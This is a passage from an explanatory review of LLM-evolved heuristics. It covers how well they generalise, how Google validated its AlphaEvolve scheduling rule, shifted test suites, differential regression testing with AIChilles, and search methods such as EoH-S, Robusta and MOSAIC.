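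Poudel and colleagues trace the difference to documents longer than 32,000 tokens. ExpectedAttention scored 0.176 on these, while FRC and three other policies that rely on attention from the end of the prompt scored exactly 0. Such policies tend to keep recent tokens and discard early ones, which may matter in a long document.

The percentages make the comparison look more precise than it is. Guessing among four options scores 0.25 on average. The uncompressed model scored about 0.288, ExpectedAttention 0.264 and FRC 0.187, so even the best was barely better than chance. A score of exactly 0 suggests that the model failed to produce usable answers, since even guessing would score higher. The result is good evidence that FRC breaks down on such documents, but only weak evidence of how much understanding ExpectedAttention preserves.

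LongBench-v2 also differs from the RULER prompts in both task and length. Two smaller tests, both with prompts of about 16,000 tokens and 75% compression, help to separate the two effects. When the task was to find a planted sentence and the policy had no access to the question, FRC scored 0.716 and ExpectedAttention 0.492. When the task was to answer multiple-choice questions about a book, FRC scored 0.02 and ExpectedAttention 0.34, compared with 0.40 without compression. Changing the task alone seems enough to reverse the ranking, although Poudel and colleagues treat the book test as exploratory.

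The search evolved an earlier policy from the same project while discarding only 12% of the cache, and the policy failed when that one setting changed. At 25% it scored about 20 points below existing methods, and at 83% about 40 points below. This failure led the researchers to search at high compression instead, where they found FRC. A similar attempt to adapt FRC to LongBench-v2 produced nothing better than the starting program in 500 iterations.

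### When a specialist is the right choice

This may not matter to a user whose inputs do not change. A company that packs the same range of products every day does not need a rule that also handles bins of capacity 100,000. If its items follow the right distribution, it should prefer c14, which saves more than 3% of the bins. An average over 12 public datasets does not predict this company's results. Nearly two-thirds of the lists in the benchmark came from one random generator, and many of the datasets were originally meant for packing with all items known in advance.

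The reply is sound, but it depends on facts that the company has to check. The first is how often unfamiliar inputs occur. On the 5,000-item Weibull lists, c14 saves 3.45 percentage points of excess bins compared with Best-Fit. On the benchmark it loses 107.36 points on average. If a share `p` of the lists is familiar and all lists need similar numbers of bins, c14 pays off only when

`3.45 p > 107.36 (1 − p)`

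which requires `p` to be above 96.9%. One unfamiliar list in 32 would cancel the savings on the other 31. The real loss could be much smaller or larger than the benchmark average, so the company should put its own figures into the formula.

An evolved specialist should also at least beat a simple rule that somebody has tuned on the same instances. Best-Fit does not use the distribution of sizes, whereas the search that produced c14 received thousands of examples of it. Herrmann and Pallez point out that most earlier research on packing random items assumed an unknown distribution, so beating Best-Fit is little evidence that the search did better than a person could with the same information. They wrote a rule with two adjustable thresholds and report that it is simpler and more efficient than the evolved rules and works on more kinds of list.

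The gain must also cover the cost of the search. Sim and colleagues, citing an earlier estimate, put this at 800 to 1,400 dollars for a FunSearch experiment. That is little for a large operator but possibly too much for a small one, especially if every change in the workload requires a new search.

### How Google tested a specialist

AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule for data centres is openly a specialist. Novikov and colleagues describe it as tailored to Google's workloads and capacity. Each job needs some processor time and some memory, and a machine that runs out of one can no longer use what remains of the other. The rule scores each machine that could take the job. If `c` is the job's processor requirement divided by the machine's free processor capacity, and `m` is the same ratio for memory, the score is

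`−(c + m + m/c + c/m)`

Suppose a job needs 4 processor cores and 16 gigabytes of memory. A machine with 8 cores and 32 gigabytes free has `c` = `m` = 0.5 and scores −3. Another with 5 cores and 64 gigabytes free has `c` = 0.8 and `m` = 0.25 and scores −4.56. The rule ranks the first machine higher. After taking the job, that machine would have half of its free cores and half of its free memory left. The second would have 48 gigabytes but only one core left, so few jobs could use its memory.

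The formula contains only ratios, so doubling every job and every machine leaves the scores unchanged. It therefore doesn't share the weakness of c12's fixed thresholds, but it could still do badly if the mix of jobs changed.

During the search, a simulator scored candidate rules on historical snapshots of jobs and machines. The researchers then compared the chosen rule with the existing one on recent workloads and capacity that had not been used in the search. They deployed the new rule across all of Google's data centres only after it did better in that comparison, and then measured its effect again. It recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources, and these measurements agreed with the simulator. By May 2025 the rule had been in use for more than a year, according to Google DeepMind (2025).

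The second step uses recent data, which include any changes since the historical snapshots were taken, and a specialized program has to handle those changes. A random sample of the historical snapshots would have had the same mix of jobs as the selection set, so it would not have tested whether the program could. Measurement after deployment then covers anything the simulator leaves out.

The design also limited the damage a bad rule could do. Google's scheduler first determines which machines can run a job, and the evolved rule only ranks those machines. A bad ranking could therefore waste capacity but could not send a job to a machine without enough memory.

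Novikov and colleagues report the gain after deployment as a single average and do not explain how they separated it from the effects of changes in the workload. Deploying a new rule on a random half of the clusters first would allow a direct comparison with the old rule over the same weeks. It would also show whether some clusters perform worse while the average improves.

### Building a shifted test suite

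A designer without Google's data can still learn a good deal before deployment by changing the test inputs, preferably one property at a time. If a program fails on lists that are longer, differently distributed and from another customer, the designer cannot tell which change caused the failure or which future inputs to worry about.

| Change | What stays the same | Example for bin packing |
|---|---|---|
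| Scale of the numbers | Order and relative sizes | Multiply all sizes and the capacity by 10 and by 1,000 |
| Number of items | Distribution and capacity | Lists of 30, 120, 1,000 and 10,000 items |
| Distribution | Number of items and capacity | Lower the smallest size from 20 to 15, 10 and 5 |
| Order | The items themselves | Sort them upwards or downwards, or group equal sizes |
| Source | Only the task | Lists from another customer, season or public dataset |

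**Scale.** The easiest test to interpret is to multiply the item sizes and the bin capacity by the same number, since the best packing does not change. Best-Fit and First-Fit also make the same choices. If the evolved program packs the items differently, it depends on absolute numbers, even if it uses the same number of bins. The number of items needs a separate test, because changing it can change the best achievable result.

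Changing the item-size distribution in small steps is more useful than making one large jump. If c12 beats Best-Fit when the smallest item is 20 or 15 and loses when it is 10, the designer knows roughly where c12 stops being useful. The steps should extend somewhat beyond the range the user expects. After that, the suite can include quite different distributions, such as a Weibull or lists with only two item sizes.

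The designer can compare a program's results across several orders of the same items, because rearranging a list doesn't change the best offline packing. Real inputs rarely arrive in random order. A warehouse may receive all its large boxes in the morning, for example, but a generator that draws each size independently will almost never produce such a list. Sim and colleagues had to shuffle most of their datasets because the original order suited offline packing, so their results provide little evidence of how programs perform on structured orders.

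**Source.** Tests on new sources should come last because a new source usually changes several properties of the input at once. The designer should hold out whole sources instead of mixing them and splitting at random. In another AlphaEvolve project, Novikov and colleagues collected the shapes of the matrices that Google's engineers multiply, used half for the search and tested on the rest. This split shows whether a program works for new shapes from the same users, but not whether it works for a new group of users. If the data are dated, the latest period makes a good extra source.

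Each kind of input needs its own paired comparison with the baseline. An overall average can hide a serious loss on a rare kind, and it depends on how many lists of each kind the designer included. It helps to decide beforehand how much of the real workload each kind represents and what loss on it would be acceptable. The designer can also test changes in combination, because two changes that are harmless separately may be harmful together. A rule that leaves large gaps might work on short lists and on small items, but not on short lists of small items.

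The test takes little computing. Running two programs on 100 lists from each of twenty kinds of input takes 4,000 runs, compared with 10,000 for the search in *Evolution of Heuristics*. If the designer revises a program in response to the results, the revised program needs new lists, as with any test set, and some of those lists need to come from at least one new source.

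## Searching for inputs on which the new program does worse

A shifted test suite contains only the changes its designer thought of. One evolved load balancer crashes when a model has 8 experts and the balancer must place 288 copies of them, a combination few people would think to try. An automatic search can find such inputs by keeping both programs fixed and varying the input, looking for cases where the evolved program does worse than the baseline.

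### Comparing two programs on the same input

Differential testing means running two programs on the same input and examining the differences. It needs no list of correct answers, because each program serves as a check on the other. Compiler developers used it in the 1990s. *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing* (Gulzar, Zhu and Han) describes its use at Google to compare two versions of a program. *APOLLO* (Jung, Hu and colleagues) automated the search for slowdowns in database systems.

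Searching for inputs on which two programs differ catches errors that fixed tests miss. Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, asked six language models to simplify or speed up Python programs without changing their behaviour. They ran each original and its rewrite on 1,000 or 2,000 generated inputs. Of 3,538 rewrites, 26% gave a different output on at least one input, and 22% of these had passed all the existing tests. The tests missed roughly the same share of faulty rewrites in a dataset with about 21 tests per problem as in one with three. Current models probably make fewer such errors than the ones in this study, which included GPT-4o, but that does not make the existing tests more thorough.

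Dristi and Dwyer could count any difference in behavior as an error because a rewritten program should behave exactly like the original. That test doesn't work for an evolved heuristic, which is supposed to behave differently. Two packing programs may put the same items into different bins and both do well, so they have to be compared by the number of bins they use.

Even a real difference in quality or validity needs investigation, because sometimes the old program is wrong. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), a discrepancy is strongest as evidence when the input meets the task's preconditions and the requirement determines the expected behaviour. In *WFDB-x* (2026), developers compared seven new versions of a software package, each in a different programming language, with the original C programs on random records. When only some of the new versions disagreed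 with the original, the new code was at fault, but when all seven agreed with each other and not with the original, the cause was an error in the C code, such as reading freed memory. A designer with evolved programs from several separate runs can compare them in the same way, though programs written by the same model may share a mistake.

Differential testing cannot reveal a fault that both programs share. For example, if the baseline and the evolved program each take an hour on some input, comparing their running times won't show that both are too slow. The evaluator therefore also needs output checks and absolute limits on time and memory.

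### Four conditions for a regression

Zhou and colleagues, who examined the 456-line program for Prism, built a tool named AIChilles to find such inputs automatically. They call the original program `P`, the evolved one `P′`, and a valid input, or workload, `w`. A run of `P` either fails, written ⊥, or produces an answer of quality `q` in time `t` with peak memory `m`. The corresponding values for `P′` are `q′`, `t′` and `m′`. The evolved program has a weakness if some valid workload meets one of these conditions:

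```
correctness:   P′(w) → ⊥  and  P(w) does not → ⊥
running time:  t′ > F_t · t
memory:        m′ > F_m · m
quality:       q′ < q
```

Failures include crashes and invalid answers, and the project's website, *AIChilles Risk Discovery*, also lists timeouts. The user chooses the factors `F_t` and `F_m`. Suppose both are 2. The old program takes 3 ms and 40 MB and scores 0.80, while the new one takes 9 ms and 50 MB and scores 0.85. The new program meets only the running-time condition, because 9 ms is more than twice 3 ms, and the slowdown still counts despite the higher score.

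Whether a program meets the time condition also depends on the size of the workloads. To place `M` models on `G` GPUs, the original program for Prism scans the GPUs once for each model, which takes about `M × G` steps. OpenEvolve's program, which is much shorter than the 456-line one, scans all the other GPUs again for every GPU it considers, which takes about `M × G²` steps. If each step takes the same time in both programs, the new program takes about 4 times as long on 4 GPUs and 64 times as long on 64. With `F_t` = 10, it would pass every test on a cluster of up to 10 GPUs.

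A designer can detect this kind of growth with a few runs by doubling the size `n` of the workload and calculating

`growth exponent ≈ log₂( t(2n) / t(n) )`

If doubling the workload raises the running time from 0.5 to 2 seconds, the exponent is 2, and a workload ten times as large will take roughly a hundred times as long. If the new program's exponent is higher than the baseline's, it will get slower relative to the baseline as workloads grow, even if both programs are fast today.

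### How AIChilles looks for bad workloads

The search should cover only valid workloads, but the information needed to identify them is often scattered through the evaluator's code. AIChilles parses that code to extract constants, default arguments and values passed to functions. A language model then infers a range for each parameter and the constraints between parameters. In Prism, for example, each model has to fit on a single GPU. Without that constraint, the search could report a crash on a workload that no cluster could run.

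The tool uses these ranges and constraints to build a sampler that generates workloads, then tests the sampler by running some of those workloads on the original program. If the original program fails, the tool revises the sampler. Zhou and colleagues added the parser because a language model alone found very different numbers of parameters from one trial to the next.

AIChilles then assigns a separate agent to each of the four conditions. After finding one crash, a single agent tended to propose similar workloads that caused the same crash. On Prism and on transaction scheduling, the single agent found only one kind of weakness, while the separate agents found three.

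Each agent modifies existing workloads to create new ones. The tool runs the evolved program on each new workload and counts how many times each line executes. If the counts are similar to those from an earlier workload, the tool skips the new one. Otherwise, it also runs the original program and compares the results. For each pattern of counts, an archive keeps the workload with the largest gap between the two programs' results, and the agents modify these archived workloads next.

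Counts of how often each line runs measure variety better than the workloads' parameters do, because two workloads with very different parameters can run the same code in the same way. These counts are also better than a record of which lines ran, because a slowdown often comes from a loop that runs far more often than usual, even when the program reaches no new lines.

Finally, the tool groups the bad workloads by the function in which the evolved program did most of its computation and counts each group as one distinct weakness. A language model writes an explanation of each group, but only the measured comparison determines whether a weakness exists.

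### Weaknesses in 30 evolved programs

Zhou and colleagues tested evolved programs for five tasks: transaction scheduling, expert load balancing, Cloudcast, Prism, and reordering database tables. They ran three search frameworks with two models each, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and took the highest-scoring program from each of the 30 combinations of task, framework and model. The frameworks were OpenEvolve; AdaEvolve, which shifts effort towards directions that are making progress; and Engram, which uses a series of fresh agents and passes an archive and a summary of results from one to the next. *AdaEvolve* (2026) reports the best results on all seven systems tasks in its own evaluation.

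AIChilles found 49 distinct weaknesses: 25 in running time, 11 in memory, 7 in correctness and 6 in quality. Almost three-quarters concern time or memory, which a score based only on answer quality does not measure. All six programs for Prism had at least one weakness. Engram's programs had only failures and slowdowns, while AdaEvolve's had all four kinds. Engram had kept the original program's structure on transaction scheduling and AdaEvolve had replaced it, which may explain part of the difference.

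The total is a rough count of causes because it depends on how the code is divided into functions. Two faults in one long function may count as one weakness, and one faulty idea spread over three functions may count as three.

The researchers compared AIChilles with four other testing methods, giving each method six hours and repeating each test five times. All the methods used the parameters AIChilles had extracted, so the comparison concerns only how they searched. The costs below are for Prism.

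| Method | How it chooses workloads | Processor hours | Model cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random fuzzing | Draws each parameter independently | 5.8 | – |
| Mutational fuzzing | Modifies the workload with the largest gap so far | 6.0 | – |
| Property-based testing | Looks for any violation of "the new program is never worse" | 6.7 | – |
| Single agent | One prompt covers all four conditions | 1.2 | $10.24 |
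| AIChilles | A separate agent for each condition, guided by line counts | 2.4 | $8.95 |

The simpler methods found some crashes but no quality regressions. On transaction scheduling, AIChilles found 12 distinct weaknesses in running time, while no other method found more than three on any task. Zhou and colleagues explain that a quality regression often requires a particular combination of parameters, so changing one parameter at a time may give no sign of progress. There were only six quality regressions in total, so the evidence about them is thin. The measure also favours AIChilles somewhat, because a search that seeks out new execution patterns is likely to reach more functions.

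The search can be quick. On Prism, load balancing and Cloudcast, AIChilles had found everything it would find within 20 to 30 minutes.

### A load balancer that runs past the end of a list

One shortcut causes both a crash and a quality regression in the program that AdaEvolve and Claude Opus 4.6 evolved for load balancing. The original program assigns copies of experts one at a time. It divides each expert's load by its current number of copies, gives the next copy to the expert with the highest result, and recalculates. In its final phase, the evolved program assigns copies in batches of 20. For each batch, it calculates the loads once, lists the most heavily loaded experts, and gives one copy to each expert on the list.

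With 8 experts and 288 copies to place, the list can have only 8 entries, but the loop is written to fill 20 places. At the ninth place it reads past the end of the list, and the program crashes. The same crash will occur with any model that has fewer than 20 experts if the final phase contains a full batch. This condition is more useful than the single example because an operator can check whether any of its models meet it.

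Limiting the batch size to the number of experts would stop the crash, but the program would still balance loads badly. A heavily loaded expert may need several copies in a row, and a list made in advance gives it only one per batch. In this invented example, four experts start with one copy each and the program has four more to assign.

| Expert | Load | Copies, one at a time | Load per copy | Copies, in one batch | Load per copy |
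|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 4 | 25 | 2 | 50 |
| B | 30 | 2 | 15 | 2 | 15 |
| C | 20 | 1 | 20 | 2 | 10 |
| D | 10 | 1 | 10 | 2 | 5 |

If each copy has its own processor, the average load is 20. The highest load is 25 with the original method, a balance of 0.8, and 50 with the batch method, a balance of 0.4. The batch method's assignment is still valid, so it would pass an output check. Zhou and colleagues found that the evolved program fell further behind the original as they added experts or layers.

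### A scheduler that keeps searching

The original transaction scheduler builds a single schedule. For each position, it samples a small, fixed number of the remaining transactions, estimates the cost of adding each, and adds the one with the lowest estimate. The program that AdaEvolve evolved with GPT-5 generates several starting schedules and improves them with a series of search methods, keeping many partial schedules in memory.

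It also stores the cost of every partial schedule it examines, along with the list of transactions in it. To build one schedule of `n` transactions, the search passes through partial schedules of length 1, 2, 3 and so on. Storing all of them takes

`1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1) / 2` entries.

That is 45,150 entries for 300 transactions and about 4.5 million for 3,000, while the original program's schedule has 3,000 entries for the larger input. The evolved program stores considerably more than 4.5 million entries in that case because it examines many schedules.

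A faulty limit also lets the running time grow. The program is supposed to stop trying to improve a schedule after a set number of attempts, but it resets the counter after every success. With a limit of 100, a run that finds 50 improvements can make up to 5,100 attempts.

The time spent computing schedules is small on the evaluator's workloads, and the better schedules raise the score, so selection did not favor programs that avoided the extra computation. In a live database, transactions that should finish in milliseconds might wait seconds for a schedule. The delay would be longest when many transactions compete for the same data, which is also when a good schedule matters most.

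More recent searches still produce elaborate schedulers for this task. The best scheduler in *FrugalEvo* (2026) scores 4,405. It builds schedules from several starting points, tries every order within short stretches of the schedule, and moves single transactions to new positions. Its score alone does not show how its running time grows with the number of transactions.

### Testing for regressions during the search

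Zhou and colleagues tried two ways of preventing these weaknesses, using AdaEvolve with Claude Opus 4.6. In one, they added warnings about all four kinds of weakness to the prompt. In the other, they ran AIChilles for 100 iterations on every candidate. If AIChilles found a bad workload, they gave the candidate a penalty of −100 and gave the model the workload and the kind of weakness as feedback. The penalty presumably replaced the score, because transaction scheduling scores are about 4,000 and subtracting 100 would hardly matter.

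The table gives the benchmark scores and the weaknesses that AIChilles still found after the warnings. Higher scores are better except on Cloudcast, where the score is a cost.

| Task | Original | Evolved | With warnings | Weaknesses despite warnings | With penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudcast | 626.2 | 627.1 | 627.1 | Correctness | 627.1 |
| Load balancing | 0.126 | 0.141 | 0.137 | Time | 0.153 |
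| Prism | 21.89 | 26.25 | 24.22 | Time, quality | 21.89 |
| Table reordering | 0.692 | 0.730 | 0.734 | Correctness | 0.712 |
| Transaction scheduling | 2,725 | 4,081 | 3,185 | Time, memory | 2,832 |

Even with warnings, every task had at least one weakness. The warnings also reduced the gain on transaction scheduling from 49% to 17% without producing a safe program. A model cannot easily predict from the code alone that a search will be too slow on an untested workload.

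With penalties, AIChilles found no weaknesses in the final programs. The gain on transaction scheduling fell to 3.9%, and the gain on Prism fell from 19% to zero. The final Prism score is exactly the same as the original program's, so the search may have returned the original program, which would explain why AIChilles found no weaknesses in it.

On load balancing, however, the score was higher with the penalties (0.153) than without them (0.141). Robustness therefore need not reduce performance, but the paper gives only one score for each setting, so the difference could be due to luck in the search.

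The 3.9% gain on transaction scheduling is what this search achieved when no candidate could be much slower than the original on any workload AIChilles tried. A user who prepares schedules overnight could accept a slower program and get a larger gain. But that user should first give the original program the same extra time, which it could use to sample more transactions at each position. Engram's scheduler similarly keeps the original rule but samples 40 transactions instead of 10, adds restarts, and finishes with a local search. If the original with extra time scores nearly as well as the evolved program, most of the gain comes from extra computation.

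### Judging whether a weakness matters

The bad workload may never occur, since an operator may have no use for 288 copies of 8 experts, an average of 36 copies each. How much a bad workload matters depends on how often it occurs, how much harm it does, and how many times the program runs. A scheduler that runs 1,000 times a second will receive a one-in-a-million workload about every 17 minutes.

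Restricting the search to realistic inputs helps show whether the failures it finds matter in practice. Namyar, Arzani and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Adversarial Inputs for Heuristics using Multi-level Optimization*, used mathematical solvers to find traffic patterns on which a routing heuristic used by Microsoft does badly. On a large network, the heuristic fell short of the best possible routing by as much as 33.9% of total capacity. When the researchers allowed only patterns in which few pairs of locations communicate, as in real traffic, the gap shrank by less than 1% for both this heuristic and another one. The bad patterns also showed that the heuristic did badly because it sent small demands along long paths. Restricting its rule for small demands to short paths made the gap 12.5 times smaller. The method requires the heuristic to be written as an optimisation problem or a set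 of constraints, so it would be hard to apply to a long evolved program.

The thresholds for time and memory should also come from the intended use. A program that takes 5 ms instead of 1 ms is five times as slow, but the slowdown may be harmless if the system needs an answer within a second. A program that takes 70 ms instead of 40 ms stays within a limit of twofold slowdown but misses a 50 ms deadline. Very short runs need repeated timing, because random delays can easily double a measurement.

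The quality condition in AIChilles has no threshold, so any loss on a valid workload, however small, counts as a weakness. The prompt for the competing single agent specified a 5% margin. Some margin is sensible for heuristics because a rule that does better on most workloads will usually do slightly worse on a few.

Passing AIChilles is weak evidence of safety for a program that AIChilles helped to select. The search rejected candidates whose weaknesses the tool could find, so any remaining weaknesses are likely to be ones it misses. For instance, if the language model inferred that a cluster has at most 64 GPUs, a program that fails at 128 would pass both during the search and afterwards. The tool also seems to miss some weaknesses within the ranges it searches. Zhou and colleagues' manual analysis describes quality regressions in Engram's program for Prism, but AIChilles's automatic search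 reported none in any of Engram's programs. The final program therefore needs a separate test with independently chosen ranges, a different model generating the workloads, and a longer search.

The comparison is also one-sided, because AIChilles looks only for workloads on which the evolved program is worse. When the original fails on a workload, the tool changes its sampler to avoid such workloads, so its results leave out any that the evolved program handles. Established baselines also have bad cases. In *The Art of Being Difficult*, Nikoleit, Anand and colleagues (2026) used FunSearch and refined its output by hand to find lists on which Best-Fit does badly even when the items arrive in random order. In whole numbers, one of their lists has six items of size 7 and seven of size 6, for bins of capacity 42. Two bins are enough if each holds items of one size. But Best-Fit nearly always mixes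 the sizes in the first bin, and no mixture adds up to exactly 42, so it needs a third bin. It uses only two bins in 8 of the 1,716 possible orders of the two sizes. Longer lists of this kind raised the proven lower bound on Best-Fit's worst expected ratio to the optimum from 1.3 to 1.5.

A fair test also searches for inputs on which the baseline does worse, using the same budget. Coleman and Krishnamachari (2024), in *Comparing Task Graph Scheduling Algorithms*, searched in both directions for every pair among 15 established methods of assigning tasks to computers. For each method, they found a workload on which it took at least twice as long as another method, and for ten methods, at least five times as long. In nearly every pair, each method beat the other on some workload. This remained true of some pairs when they allowed only workloads modelled on real scientific software. On one such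 workload, the HEFT method took about 20% longer than the MaxMin method, and on another, MaxMin took about 11% longer than HEFT. If either had been the baseline and the other the evolved program, searching only for inputs on which the evolved program does worse would have found a regression.

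## Changing the search so that its programs generalise

Once a designer knows which inputs break an evolved program, the most direct fix is to penalise candidates that fail on them. AIChilles's penalties removed the weaknesses that AIChilles could find, but they also removed most of the gain on transaction scheduling. Other methods change what the model is given, which programs the search keeps, or which instances it uses to score them. The researchers who proposed these methods usually generated the test inputs themselves, so the origin of those inputs matters as much as the size of the gain.

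### Explaining failures to the model

In *Robust Heuristic Algorithm Design with LLMs*, Karimi, Rouhana and colleagues (2025) worked on the Microsoft routing heuristic that Namyar and colleagues had analysed with mathematical solvers. The heuristic sends small traffic demands along their shortest paths, then routes the large ones optimally through the remaining capacity.

In an invented example, a link can carry 100 units, and one demand of 100 units can use only that link. Ten smaller demands of 5 units each have their shortest path over the same link, but could take a detour with room for 50 units. The heuristic places the small demands on the link first, so only half of the large one fits and the network carries 100 units. If the large demand is placed first and the small ones take the detour, the network carries 150.

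The researchers' system, Robusta, looks for such cases before it evolves anything. A solver finds traffic patterns on which the heuristic performs far worse than optimal routing, and a second tool groups them into regions where the heuristic fails in similar ways. Robusta also records where the heuristic's routes differ from the optimal ones. One language model describes what a region's bad patterns have in common, and another uses that description to suggest changes. A search like FunSearch then evolves a separate heuristic for each region. For a region like the example above, this search produced a heuristic that serves the largest demands first.

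The experiment used a network of 20 nodes and 30 links, five regions, and 1,500 held-out traffic patterns. Plain FunSearch's heuristics reduced the largest shortfall on these patterns to 14% of the original heuristic's, a cut of 86%, and Robusta's reduced it to 0.5%, a cut of 99.5%. The reported 28-fold improvement is the ratio of 14% to 0.5%. The mean shortfall also fell, to 2.07% of the original heuristic's largest shortfall with FunSearch and 0.01% with Robusta.

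To find worst-case inputs, the solver needs a mathematical model of the heuristic, and language models could not produce one for the evolved code. Karimi and colleagues therefore searched for these inputs only once, using the original heuristic, and reused them throughout. The held-out patterns seem to come from the same analysis, so the 28-fold figure describes inputs that were bad for the original heuristic, and the evolved ones may have different weaknesses.

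The gain was smaller on a network of 196 nodes. The original heuristic's worst shortfall there was 46%, and a heuristic evolved on the smaller network reduced it to 27% without further changes. So 59% of the original shortfall remained, compared with 0.5% on the smaller network.

The explanations seem to help. In a one-step comparison, the researchers gave the model either no failures, examples of failures, examples with explanations, or suggestions distilled from both. The suggestions worked best, which Karimi and colleagues attribute to prompt length, since raw examples and explanations make the prompt much longer. Most of the computation goes into the solver, which is slow on large problems, and into running a separate search for each region. When using the resulting heuristics, the operator also has to recognise which region the current traffic belongs to, or run several heuristics in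 parallel and keep the best result.

### Evolving a set of heuristics

Robusta needs a tool that divides the inputs into regions beforehand. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *EoH-S*, extended *Evolution of Heuristics* to look for a small set of heuristics with different strengths, without defining any regions. If *f*ᵢ(*h*) is the cost of heuristic *h* on instance *i*, the search minimises

`F(H) = (1/m) Σ_i min_{h in H} f_i(h)`

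In words, it takes the best result that any member of the set `H` achieves on each of the `m` instances and averages these results. A heuristic that is poor on average can therefore be worth including in `H` if it does very well on a few instances.

The next table gives invented percentages of excess bins for three packing rules on four lists.

| Rule | List 1 | List 2 | List 3 | List 4 | Average |
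|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 9 | 9 | 5 |
| B | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

C is the best single rule, but the best pair is A and B, which together average 1, while either of them paired with C averages 2. An ordinary search that keeps the rules with the best averages would keep C first and might discard both A and B.

EoH-S can also miss the best pair. In each generation it keeps the heuristic with the best average, then repeatedly adds whichever one lowers `F` most. In this example it would start with C and reach an `F` of 2, while the best pair reaches 1. A theorem guarantees that ten heuristics chosen this way achieve at least 59% of the improvement over the best single heuristic that the best ten from the same candidates would achieve.

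A and B average 1 only if the user always picks the right heuristic. When a problem can be solved in advance, such as planning a delivery route, the user can run both and keep the better answer, though running ten heuristics takes ten times the computation. This doesn't work for online bin packing, because each placement is final and the user can't know which heuristic is best until the list ends. The user needs a selector that predicts the best heuristic from what is known beforehand. If the selector picks wrongly for a share *p* of the lists, A and B average 1 + 8*p*, which is worse than C alone once *p* exceeds 25%.

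Liu and colleagues evolved ten packing rules on 128 Weibull lists of 200 to 2,000 items. The search tried 2,000 candidates and took under two hours on one processor. The table shows excess bins in percent. The score for each set of ten is based on whichever rule did best on each list. ReEvo is a search that adds written reflections on earlier results. The "earlier rule" is a single rule published with *Evolution of Heuristics*.

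| Lists | Best-Fit | Earlier rule | ReEvo's top ten | EoH-S's ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200–500 items, capacity 100 (used in the search) | 6.27 | 12.16 | 5.80 | 5.15 |
| 1,000 items, capacity 500 | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| 5,000 items, capacity 200 | 1.61 | 0.44 | 1.25 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 items, capacity 500 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.10 |

The comparison with ReEvo is fair because both sets benefit from hindsight, and EoH-S wins clearly on the longer lists. Even the top hundred heuristics from the competing searches did not easily match its ten. EoH-S has less of an advantage over the earlier rule, which needs no selector and comes within 0.11 points of the best of the ten on lists of 5,000 items. However, that rule does badly on short lists, and no single rule in the table does well on both short and long lists. This suggests that a set is useful because it can hold a rule for each.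 Knowing roughly how many items will arrive may be enough to choose between them.

On public bin-packing collections the gains were mostly tiny, for example 15.2% excess bins compared with 15.3%. The exception was Scholl-Hard, where the excess fell from 13.8% to 9.5%. The bin-packing comparison leaves out Best-Fit, which did well on public collections in tests by Sim and colleagues. The gain was larger on the problem of finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities. On a public library of maps, the best of EoH-S's ten tours averaged 9.3% longer than the reference tour, compared with 16.5% for the best of ReEvo's ten.

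A search can also use this idea without returning a set. Cheng and colleagues say that GEPA chooses parents from the programs that no other program beats across all the validation instances, so programs that do well on only some instances can still be parents. When they ran it with GPT-5 on the spot-machine problem, GEPA was the only one of three systems to achieve a lower average cost than the human-designed policy (99.1 against 101.7). GEPA differs from the other two systems in several ways, so its choice of parents may not be the reason.

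### Letting the instances change

A set can only specialise in the kinds of instance that the search contains. *MOSAIC* (Gungordu, Xiong and Fekri, 2026) evolves the instances as well. It divides the possible instances into a grid by measurable features. For example, in the knapsack problem, where the task is to choose the most valuable items within a weight limit, one axis is the correlation between the items' values and weights, and the other is the share of the total weight that fits. Each cell stores up to three instances, the heuristic that does best on them, and notes in English about what works there.

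In each round, MOSAIC picks pairs of heuristics that win in distant parts of the grid. A language model writes a program that generates and alters instances, and an evolutionary loop keeps those with the highest ratio

`cost of heuristic 1 / cost of heuristic 2`

The loop then runs again to find instances with the lowest ratio. Instances from both runs enter the grid. The model compares the two heuristics and writes new notes, which guide the next heuristics. A heuristic tuned to peculiarities of the current instances should soon lose its lead, because later rounds add instances on which it does badly.

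The same pressure can make the instances unlike anything a user would meet. MOSAIC rewards instances for separating heuristics and for filling empty cells, but not for being realistic. Suppose it compared c14 with Best-Fit. On 100 items of size 20, c14 uses five times as many bins, so lists of identical items would score very well, and the search would concentrate on packing them. MOSAIC partly guards against this by choosing its final heuristics on ordinary random instances. A designer could also confine the generator to the user's range of inputs and keep some real instances permanently in the grid.

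Most of the benefit came from keeping specialists rather than from changing the instances. On the round-trip problem, the full system's tours averaged 9.57% longer than optimal, compared with 10.24% with a fixed set of instances and 13.12% without the grid and its specialists. A designer can also keep specialists with a fixed but varied set of instances.

Gungordu and colleagues evolved heuristics on maps of 50 cities and tested them on up to 200 cities in four layouts, such as rings and grids. With GPT-5-nano, the best of five MOSAIC heuristics averaged 10.96% above the optimum at 200 cities, compared with 14.05% for EoH-S. But on knapsack problems with 500 items, a simple rule that takes the item with the highest value per unit of weight fell only 0.135% short of the optimum. The best of three MOSAIC heuristics did worse than this rule, falling 0.177% short, while the best of five beat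 it at 0.118%.

MOSAIC's heuristics were also tested on 22 maps from a public library that the search had not used. The best of five MOSAIC heuristics on each map averaged 9.50% above the optimum, compared with 10.84% for EoH-S and 11.85% for Christofides' method, a hand-written algorithm from 1976. Christofides' method matched or beat MOSAIC on six maps, even though it had one attempt at each and MOSAIC had five. The MOSAIC result also comes from the best of several runs. A MOSAIC run cost about 32 cents in model calls and took 22 minutes, compared with 15 cents and 41 minutes for a competing tree search.

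### Evolving across several problems

*Multi-Task Evolution for Zero-Shot Cross-Problem Generalization Using LLMs* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, October 2026) went further and tested heuristics on problems with different rules. In its vehicle-routing experiment, vehicles with limited capacity serve customers. Four optional rules add time windows, add pickups, limit route length, or let vehicles finish away from the depot. The system, MECo, evolves heuristics on instances of only the four problems that have exactly one of these rules. The test also includes the problem with no optional rule and the 11 problems that combine two or more.

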